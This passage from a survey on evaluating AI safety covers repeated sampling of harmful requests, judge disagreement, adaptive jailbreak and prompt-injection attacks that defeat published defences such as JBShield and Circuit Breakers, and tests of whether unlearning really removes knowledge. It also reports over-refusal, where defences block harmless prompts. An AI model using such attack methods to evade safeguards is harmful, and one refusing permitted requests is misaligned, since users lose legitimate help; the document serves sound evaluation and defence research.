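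The weights are never all equal, and the method works badly when they vary a lot. If the altered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answer the original would give, a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate, and a sample that misses them will make the risk look too low. Altering the model more strongly produces more harmful answers but also increases the mismatch with the original. For every model, the automatically chosen settings had the lowest error of those Angell and colleagues tried.

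The estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with brute-force sampling of 10,000. That comparison left out requests for which brute force found nothing harmful, so it provides little evidence about the smallest risks. A request with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Some published estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion, and these rest on the mathematics rather than a direct count.

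### New wordings and new requests

Because the estimate takes little compute, researchers can test many versions of the same request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four because of biohazard risk. The rewordings mostly kept the meaning and were not designed as attacks, yet they often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

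Picking the worst of 25 estimates will exaggerate the effect if the estimates are noisy, so the researchers checked by sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Switching to the rewording with the highest estimated risk raised the share of requests that produced a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A recovery study that uses one fixed wording could therefore miss a large change in risk, even if it samples each request many times.

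No test can include every wording, but the spread of risks across tested requests can help to forecast the risk on new ones. Let F be the share of requests whose per-request risk is at or below some threshold. If new requests come independently from the same population, then:

chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n

If 0.1% of requests carry a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new requests will include at least one of them.

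Angell and colleagues tested this forecast on their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to forecast than requests on new subjects.

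The forecast belongs to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, but Angell and colleagues use only the risks they observed. If no tested request has a risk above a given threshold, their formula gives a zero chance that any new request will. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the theory's standard curves to extend the forecast beyond the highest observed risk. Because repeated sampling required too much computation, it measured the probability of particular handwritten harmful answers in place of the full risk. Both approaches assume that future requests resemble the tested ones.

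### Judges disagree most about rare answers

All these results depend on the judge classifying very rare events correctly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. The table again gives the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful.

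| Judge | One answer | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring rules | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

With one answer per request, the three automatic judges agree completely, so a study using that test would have no reason to doubt any of them. With 100 answers per request, their results differ by up to 50 points, partly because the model sometimes produces incoherent text that contains words from the request but no refusal. The 42% figure comes from one author's subjective reading, so it is only a rough check, but it suggests that a large share of requests did produce a harmful answer.

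Repetition magnifies false positives, so a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless answers would produce Nguyen and colleagues' 50% even if no answer were harmful. With 10,000 attempts, an error rate of about 1 in 7,400 would produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. To show that a judge's error rate is below that, researchers would need to test it on about 22,000 harmless answers and find no mistakes.

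The same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests given to Olmo-3-7B, which is evidence against such a large effect. If false positives were spread evenly across requests, the judge wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. A similar error rate on Llama's answers could explain only a small part of the 74%. But a judge's error rate can vary between the models it judges. Larsen found that one judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different verdicts on 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.4% for Llama 3.1.

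Judges also miss harmful answers, which would make repeated-sampling results too low. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a human audit of 500 of the four million answers that a small Qwen model gave to randomly altered requests. Two judges, Granite and the HarmBench classifier, had scored the answers. Of the answers each judge flagged, 14% were harmful for Granite and 79% for HarmBench. But of the harmful answers that at least one of them flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%. Three of the 96 answers that both judges passed were also harmful. A judge that is stricter about what it flags therefore gives a more believable count of failures but can miss most of them.

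One confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that a model can fail on a particular request. Reviewers can read the flagged answers for each request until they confirm one, which takes far less labelling than checking a random sample of millions. This wouldn't find failures that the judge missed.

### Baselines that look worse than they are

A high baseline score can also mean that the test requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues' benchmark, whose political requests came up in the last section, has 160 requests in 16 categories. Its published baselines, with one answer per request and no jailbreak, ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories they reached 80% to 94%.

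Chouldechova and colleagues reread the 160 requests and found many that the companies' policies, on any reasonable reading, allow a model to answer. In the adult-content category, for example, a model behaves correctly when it gives tips on using adult dating apps or explains how subscriptions to adult websites work and how adult performers manage their online presence.

Baseline models fail on more requests when asked repeatedly. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2, 83% of the requests produced at least one answer judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the original benchmark scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Plain repetition therefore did better than most of the attacks, although the comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges. This is a good reason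 to compare jailbreaks with repeated plain requests, but it is poor evidence that the baseline model is dangerous, because some of the requests were harmless and such a high temperature can produce incoherent text.

Larsen's results raise a similar doubt about how much of the variation in answers involves serious harm. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of his requests received at least two different verdicts among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average share across models from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same verdict, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen assigned these categories by keyword, so they are rough, but the models' answers seem to vary most when it is unclear whether answering does any harm.

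Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An index like this would penalise a repair that lowered a model's attack success rate by making it refuse too many harmless requests.

### How harmful the rare answers are

Even when the request is harmful and the judge is right, a yes-or-no verdict gives little information about how much damage an answer could do. Angell and colleagues' requests include poisoning a neighbour's dog, starting a cult and dishonestly disputing a credit card charge. One answer that met their threshold was presented as general information about making a fake passport and included a warning that doing so is illegal. It would count the same as a complete and accurate set of instructions.

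Harm also depends on whether the person asking can recognise a useful answer. Anyone can recognise a threatening letter, and it does harm as soon as someone sends it. Someone looking for a dangerous chemical procedure may have to pick one correct answer out of thousands of refusals and plausible mistakes, which takes some of the expertise they wanted from the model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. For requests like this, success over 10,000 attempts probably overstates how much the model helps an attacker.

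Few attackers would send a request 10,000 times, since rewording it is quicker. Very small risks matter more for a model with many users. Angell and colleagues give the example of a service that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It would produce about one harmful answer a day, though any one user would be unlikely to notice a problem. The right number of attempts for a recovery test therefore depends on whether the concern is one persistent person or all users combined.

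### Frontier models

Angell and colleagues tested fairly small open models that don't write out their reasoning before answering, using single requests rather than conversations. Their results may not carry over to the leading commercial models, which have had more safety training. Companies can also add safeguards outside the model's weights. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where safety instructions precede every conversation, than through its API without those instructions.

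The public figures for frontier models mostly describe a single attempt or an average, and they vary widely with the test. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave no harmful answers to 20 plain requests with one attempt each. The paper reports no repeat attempts, on the grounds that a 0% baseline "makes additional repetitions uninformative". But repetition would be informative, because a clean result on 20 requests is compatible with a harm rate of up to 14%, and more attempts could show whether the true rate is close to zero.

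The same model, GPT-5.4, failed 58% of the prompts in *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children. The prompts range from a teenager who prefers talking to the AI over classmates to a question about befriending isolated children on a game server. GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5, failed 21.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3%. These prompts need judgement rather than a flat refusal, so the rates aren't comparable with those for ordinary harmful requests. But they show that a model with no failures on one set of prompts can fail often on another.

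*Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of the model's answers to single harmful requests were harmless. If the other 2.16% were harmful, the share of requests that fail at least once in 100 attempts could be anywhere from about 2% to 89%, depending on how the risk is spread across requests. The benchmarking company Gray Swan publishes results for 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its headline figures are also for one attempt, and they measure how often jailbreak attacks succeed, not how often models fail on plain requests.

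Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most of these models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare events without that access. It divides the path to a rare event into increasingly extreme stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. The study used this method to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers, but not how often they write harmful ones.

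Results on harmless tasks suggest that frontier models still vary between attempts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind exam that tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Models may refuse harmful requests more consistently than they answer easy questions. A developer with access to the weights can check this by running Angell and colleagues' method on both the original and the repaired model.

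## Jailbreak defences tested by attackers who adapt

When a model refuses a plain harmful request, attackers can reword it. Developers try to stop this with jailbreak defences, such as a safety reminder in every prompt, extra training, or a filter on prompts and answers. To test a defence, researchers usually collect jailbreak prompts and measure their attack success rate on the model with and without the defence. If the defence lowers the rate to about that of plain harmful requests, they conclude that it works.

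This design changes the system but keeps the attacks the same, whereas real attackers would respond to the change. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be misleading. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 harmful requests, with five attempts at each. Plain requests had a success rate of 7%. Three well-known jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character all scored 0%, probably because developers had trained the model to resist them. On Vicuna, an older model, the same jailbreaks scored between 95% and 100%. A test that used only these three would put GPT-4o's attack success rate below its plain-request baseline. But an attack that disguises the request in a different way succeeded on 98% of requests when given 36 attempts at each, compared with 8% for 36 plain attempts.

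Attackers can choose which attack to use, so a defence should be judged by the highest success rate of any available attack. Test results are often averages across attacks. Suppose ten attacks each succeed on 60% of requests, and a defence completely blocks nine of them. The average falls from 60% to 6%, but an attacker who switches to the tenth attack still succeeds 60% of the time.

Researchers can't try every attack, so a test gives only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, usually give a more realistic limit. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker. This model reads each reply and revises its next prompt, so it can learn where the defence fails.

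### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 existing defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers tested two of the defences against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. For each defence, they followed the original test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations, some used an attacker model that learned from rewards, and some searched automatically for better prompts. People also attacked the defences by hand. Every attacker could use the result of one attempt to improve the next.

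Adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds an optimised safety text to each prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt its own harmful answers. Attack success rates also rose against prompt-injection defences, from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones for MetaSecAlign, and from as low as 1% to over 95% for Spotlighting.

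Two defences did somewhat better. PIGuard, a filter, kept the rate to 71%. With MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, the rate was 76% when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker did.

More than 500 people took part in an online attack competition. On a selection of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure pools everyone's attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the search.

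The percentages aren't comparable across defences because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the results. For most of these defences, a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks was poor evidence of security.

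Other researchers have also found weaknesses in the two jailbreak defences. Derya and Sunar (2026) report in *Revisiting JBShield* that Schwinn and Geisler achieved 100% attack success against both released Circuit Breakers models by manipulating a model's internal representation of the prompt. Luo and Han found that RPO reduced attack success on two older models by an average of only 2.2% of its original level, even though they hadn't chosen their attacks to defeat it.

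Some newer prompt-injection defences check each action a model tries to take, and their developers again report attack success rates near zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an adaptive test for them and says nobody yet knows whether the defences can withstand a strong attack.

### JBShield's first claim, retest and repair

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2025) found that models still detect the harmful content in a jailbreak prompt, but that the jailbreak adds a second internal signal that makes them more likely to comply. The paper's defence measures both signals and flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if both are above a threshold. It then strengthens the harmful-content signal and weakens the jailbreak signal while the model answers.

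Across nine attacks and five models, JBShield reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. For five of the attacks, the researchers generated new prompts against the defended model, which made this a harder test than many. They also ran three adaptive attacks that tried to manipulate both signals, with 50 prompts per attack on each model. None succeeded on Llama-3-8B, and the highest success rate on any model was 18%.

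Derya and Sunar could not repeat the adaptive test exactly, because the original paper doesn't describe the attacks in full and they found no public code. They designed their own attack on Llama-3-8B, which exploits the fact that the detector flags a prompt only when both signals are high, so an attacker can avoid detection by keeping either one low. In the main experiment, 53.4% of the attack prompts got past the detector and produced a harmful answer. When Derya and Sunar also applied JBShield's correction to the model's internal signals, 30.7% still succeeded.

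These percentages cover only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced an attack prompt. The attack succeeded on 47 requests against the detector and 27 against the full defence. A simpler attack that targeted only the detector also succeeded on 47 requests. Its success rate was lower, at 50%, only because it produced more prompts (94).

JBShield may still provide some protection. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues reported a 64% success rate for a related attack on undefended Llama-3-8B, though they used different requests.

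Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement called RTV. It measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's tendency to refuse, at three layers of the network for each of the prompt's last five tokens, which gives 15 measurements. It compares the pattern with those of ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones, and flags any prompt that fits neither. Ordinary harmful prompts can pass because the model normally refuses them. When set to wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield. When set to wrongly flag 1%, it caught 81%.

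Derya and Sunar, who designed RTV, attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, and their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests. They tested only one model, and, like JBShield's original 0%, the figure comes from designers attacking their own defence.

Attackers facing RTV may also do better by switching to PAIR, an older attack that writes natural-sounding text. RTV detected only 58% of PAIR prompts, while JBShield's detection accuracy on PAIR was 77%. The model would still refuse many of the prompts that RTV missed, since PAIR succeeded on only 30% of requests to undefended Llama-3-8B in Zhang, Zhai and colleagues' tests.

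### How the judge changes the result

The choice of judge can determine whether a defence has anything to fix. Nguyen and colleagues, whose judges disagreed about repeated plain requests, also compared the judges on eight jailbreaks. For each attack, they sent 50 harmful requests to each of three models, giving 150 cases. The table shows the success rates for three of the attacks and for plain requests, before any defence.

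| Attack | Answers considered per request | List of refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack uses languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, so the first judge counts them as successful attacks.

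Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks all translated requests. With the list of refusal phrases as the judge, the filter would appear to remove a very serious weakness. But with Qwen3-30B as the judge, the translation attack already succeeds less often than plain requests, so its success rate is below baseline before the filter is added. The persuasion attack is a much bigger problem by Qwen3-30B's judgements, but a developer relying on the classifier would have little reason to work on it.

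Judges disagree about longer conversations too. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the model. They first scored each attack with the judge from its own paper, then counted only successes on which three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, the success rate of an attack called FITD fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Crescendo moved from fourth to second, and FITD from third to last. Requiring agreement can only lower a success rate, so the lower figures may miss some harmful answers.

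Judge errors are a particular problem in adaptive tests because an automated attacker that learns from a judge's scores may elicit harmless answers that the judge scores as harmful. This is a good reason to check apparent successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

### Harmless requests that a defence blocks

A defence can also reach the baseline through over-refusal, which a test made up of harmful requests can't detect.

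Luo and Han measured this drawback for three combinations of defences on two small commercial models. They used 200 harmful requests and five attacks, each with a fixed number of attempts. To measure over-refusal, they used 250 prompts from XSTest that look harmful but are harmless. Without any defence, neither model refused any of these. They also measured the quality of answers to ordinary instructions.

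| Defences | Model | Reduction in attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0% | 7.6% | +1.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% | 8.0% | −0.5% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.3% | 8.0% | −1.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.1% | 7.2% | −2.5% |
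| Two input filters | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.4% | 1.2% | −6.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 1.2% | −10.1% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest combination of defences stopped every attack in the test but also blocked 19 of the 250 harmless prompts. Luo and Han describe these as extreme borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The lightest combination blocked only three harmless prompts but reduced answer quality the most. A developer who checked only refusals of harmless prompts, or only answer quality, could choose the wrong defence.

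The defences may reduce attack success less than reported. Luo and Han selected their attacks using undefended models and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences. Harmless prompts would still be refused even if attackers later found a way around the filters.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are jailbreaks. A detector with RTV's 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50,000 harmless prompts to catch at most 100 attacks.

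### Measuring the cost to the attacker

Some people who try to break a chatbot's defences copy a prompt from the internet and give up when it fails. Testing a defence on known jailbreaks is a reasonable way to estimate how well it handles them. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, even though they broke every filter they tested.

A defence that a determined expert can always break may still be worth having if breaking it takes much longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures this time in hours of expert work. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. For two leading models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on one and more than seven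 hours on the other.

If researchers recorded only whether an attacker eventually succeeded, both models would get the same result. The institute credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, but the comparison is between two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of any one defence. To do that, testers would have to attack the same model with and without the defence and record how long each attack took to succeed.

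The institute argues that delaying misuse gives society time to prepare, even if some attackers eventually succeed. It also expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. However, these times measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not to copy one. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness. If somebody publishes the seven-hour attack, the next person may need only minutes, unless the developer fixes the weakness first.

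The protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's attack team, puts the time needed to break the safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Such figures can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

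Researchers can also plot success against the number of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, to show how much each attack depends on repeated tries. In the *MT-JailBench* experiments, using each attack's own judge, cutting the limit from 50 exchanges to 10 and restricting retries reduced the success rate of an attack called ActorBreaker on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 30.8%. The rate for another attack, Crescendo, rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%. A company that bans users after repeated suspicious requests might therefore stop many ActorBreaker attacks but few Crescendo attacks.

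The number of attempts doesn't fully measure the resources an attacker uses, since some attacks need much more computation per attempt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, therefore also reports the average time and amount of text that each attack uses.

Measures of attacker effort should include failed attacks. Derya and Sunar report that their best attack on RTV took an average of 514.5 search rounds, 13 times the average of 39.6 for their attack on JBShield. The JBShield average appears to leave out the 12 requests for which the search found no attack prompt. If each of those ran to the limit of 600 rounds, the attacker needed about 230 rounds per success against JBShield's detector and 7,350 against RTV, or roughly 32 times as many. But PAIR needs only about 20 queries per request, so an attacker who can use it has little reason to run the longer search.

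## Unlearning and the model that never learned

Unlearning is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas jailbreak defences leave it there and are meant to stop it coming out. If unlearning works, an attacker who gets past the defences gains nothing. The natural reference for judging it is therefore a retain model, which never learned the material, but for most large models nobody has trained one.

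### Three targets

The most direct target is the retain model's score. Training a retain model is practical when the unwanted data is a small, late addition to training. The TOFU benchmark, for example, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train one model on all 200 authors, make it unlearn 20, and compare it with a retain model trained only on the other 180.

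Text about weapons is scattered through the web pages used in the first and most expensive stage of a model's training, so building a retain model would require repeating that stage. Most studies use chance accuracy as the target instead. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are close to weapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a method counts as successful if it lowers the model's score to about that level.

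The third target is unchanged performance on other knowledge. Researchers often measure this with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

Chance accuracy is a poor substitute for a retain model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary data and two on data with documents about dangerous biology filtered out. The table shows their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

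| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 questions that models can guess from the options alone | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered models had seen little of the material but still scored about 40%. Much of that score comes from clues in the answer options. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. The filters may have let some relevant documents through, so a few of the points above chance could reflect real knowledge. But the filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the test that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. If the target were 25%, the score expected from chance, the stronger filter would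 appear to have removed only 46% of the knowledge it should have, because (52.8 − 39.9) / (52.8 − 25) = 0.46.

A model that does score 25% may have lost the ability to choose an answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model after NPO, a method that trains it to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. The model scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions under every sampling setting. When the researchers added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It wrote gibberish when given the questions without any options.

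### Five examples bring the knowledge back

A model can also score low on a test of knowledge it still has. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2024 test by Łucki and colleagues of RMU, a method that pushes a model's internal representation of dangerous text in a random direction while keeping its representation of other text in place. RMU reduced one model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. After further training on just five examples from outside the material RMU was meant to remove, accuracy returned to 62.4%.

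A relearning test briefly trains an unlearned model further to see how quickly the removed knowledge returns. (Similarly, some repair studies expose a recovered model to bad training again.) In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using seven unlearning methods that had each reduced its accuracy on facts about celebrities to 0%. They retrained each version on a tenth of the removed facts and tested it on others. Accuracy ranged from 14.8% to 68.4%, depending on the method. Training on 1,000 harmless examples of following instructions also restored accuracy to between 13% and 33%. The percentages fit tests with only a few dozen questions (68.42% is 13/19, for instance), so small differences between methods mean little, but a range of more than 50 points is hard to dismiss.

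Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a stricter version of the test. They divided the material to be removed into two parts that shared as little information as possible, made the model unlearn both, retrained it on the larger part and tested it on the smaller. The table shows four variants of one method, MLP Breaking, which changes the outputs of some layers so that they no longer resemble the originals. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

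| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The second and fourth variants have nearly identical scores after unlearning but are 20 points apart after relearning, so a study that measured only the first score would have rated them equally good.

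CIR and MCU, which is Xiao and colleagues' own method, both concern the directions in which a model's internal values vary. A few main directions account for most of the variation between texts. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the model along those directions, and further training on similar text soon changes it back. According to Xiao and colleagues, the share of a change that relearning reverses is approximately:

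share reversed = 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. MCU therefore leaves the main directions out of the unlearning objective. The formula treats the network as roughly linear, so it is more useful for explaining the pattern than for making predictions.

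The study also reports how many points each model regains, and this measure overstates MCU's benefit. Adding MCU to the CIR variant cuts the gain from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of that reduction occurs because the MCU version forgot less during unlearning. The score after relearning is a fairer comparison.

### What leaks over 128 answers

Relearning changes the model's weights, but removed knowledge can also reappear without any further training. Reisizadeh and colleagues' measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

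leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)

Each S is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer matches the removed one. When answers can only score 0 or 1, leak@k is the success rate over k attempts, counting leaks instead of harmful answers. To estimate it, the researchers sample n = 200 answers to each question and count the number c that leak:

estimated leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

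C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the 200 include no leaks. If two of the 200 leak, a draw of 64 has a 54% chance of including at least one.

On TOFU, a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the true one. These are the results with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1:

| Model | One answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
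|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retain model | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| After GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| After LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| After RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the retain model, which never saw the facts about the 20 authors, gave the true answer to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts, so many of the facts must be guessable. Another of the study's benchmarks includes a question about the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666. A retain model that had never read the article gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts.

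Compared with the retain model, which never learned the material, GradDiff and NPO do leave some knowledge in place. But BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak slightly less than the retain model at 128 answers, and with only one answer, LoUK leaks less than a third as often.

RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning, finds the answers that leak and trains against them. If the aim is to keep certain facts from ever appearing, its 4.1% is an excellent result. It imitates ignorance less convincingly, because a model that avoids the true answer even when guessing probably retains some trace of what that answer is. An attacker who collected the model's guesses might notice which plausible answer was missing.

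Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. It barely rose with more attempts when the researchers used a temperature of 0.2 and allowed only the most probable tokens. Multiple-choice tests are poorly suited to this measure, because random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had the model answer in its own words.

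### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that many of these tests can't separate knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge that the test put in. Their first example is a prompt. Łucki and colleagues had also searched for a string of 100 tokens that would bring back the removed knowledge when placed before a question. With this string, the unlearned model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 biology questions correctly. Feng and colleagues compare the information needed to specify that many correct answers with the information the string can hold, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

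needed: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string could in principle contain the answers, but it probably didn't contain most of them, because the search used fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues tested the idea with a small Llama model. They trained a copy on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, used seven of the questions to search for a string that worked on this copy, and then gave the string to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though it had never undergone unlearning.

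The string may not have carried any biological knowledge. A hint to prefer longer options would take far fewer than 1,500 bits, and following that rule alone scores 46%. Another result from Feng and colleagues supports this reading. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took its most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

Relearning tests have the same problem. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Facts about one invented author should not help a model answer questions about another, but accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no forgotten knowledge to recover, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and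 answers were written. If an unlearned model had improved by the same amount, a researcher could easily have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

Models also relearned from fewer examples when the new training data had the same format as the data used for unlearning, for instance when both were multiple-choice questions. Relearning usually restored the original accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored the most probable letter, but not when they scored the probability of each answer's full text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

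The paper draws two principles from these results. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. To limit it, the paper suggests giving attackers a fixed, published information budget. Downstream task awareness means that a test should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including written answers as well as multiple choice.

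They also recommend a test for memorised text that largely avoids the injection problem. It divides the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. If a 10-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model. A high ratio is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low one is inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it.

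### The same test for a model that never learned

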